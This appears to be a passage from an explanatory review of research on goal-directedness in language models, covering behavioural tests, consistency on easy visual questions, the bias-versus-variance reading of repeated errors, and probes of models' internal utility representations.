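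*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the difficulty of separating an agent's goals from its ability. It first tests what the agent can do, then changes the agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent behaved much the same when these changes left a task equally difficult, and it coped well when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. Harder tasks affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant features that looked like goals. The effect of those features counts against the view that the assigned goal alone explains what the agent does.

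### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The newest evidence on consistency comes from questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 prompts, in groups of four similar prompts. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed across repeated tries and similar prompts, their average fell to 86%.

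The drop could come from erratic behaviour or from consistent errors. Suppose a model gets 97% of single answers right and has to get all four prompts in a family right. If its mistakes are random and independent, it succeeds on about 88% of families (0.97⁴). If it instead always fails the same 3% of prompts, about 16 of them, and each is in a different family, it fails 16 of the 136 families and again succeeds on about 88%. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the errors are nearly all variance in the first case and all bias in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires running the same prompts repeatedly.

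Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and the most consistent model got 92.4% of families right every time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by the leading models over the previous six months. So consistency on easy questions has been rising with capability, as Hägele and colleagues also found. This has little to do with goals, because about 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which don't show that a model is pursuing a different aim.

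### From consistent behaviour to a goal inside

These studies measure different things, so their results can differ without contradiction. Suppose a travel assistant has to find the cheapest flight. It ranks any list of flights perfectly by price, so it would score high on Mazeika and colleagues' test. But it searches only two websites when it could search ten, which would lower its score on Everitt and colleagues' test. If it also picks the two at random, its errors will vary between attempts, and Hägele and colleagues would call them incoherent. A more capable version might improve on one of these measures without improving on the others.

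Nearly all of this evidence concerns the weaker reading of the goal-directed model, in which goals only describe behaviour. The choices models made in Mazeika and colleagues' study support that reading, more strongly for larger models, but only for stated preferences between short descriptions. The tower-building results from Everitt and colleagues support it in part, since the models did much of what the goal required but less than they were capable of. The scattered errors on long tasks limit it, because knowing a model's goal is little help in predicting failures that vary from one attempt to the next.

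Behaviour alone can't establish the stronger reading, which requires that a stable representation of the goal cause the behaviour. Two of the studies also examined the models' internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity as it processes a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices themselves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasons.

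A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. One could probably also train a probe to estimate a description's word count, but that would not show that the model chooses by length. A better test would change the internal activity to raise the probe's estimate for the parrot, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model chooses the parrot more often. If the same change also affected its answers to open questions and its actions during a long task, that would be evidence of a goal in the stronger sense. If it affected only the choice between A and B, the probe would have found only a habit of answering one kind of question.
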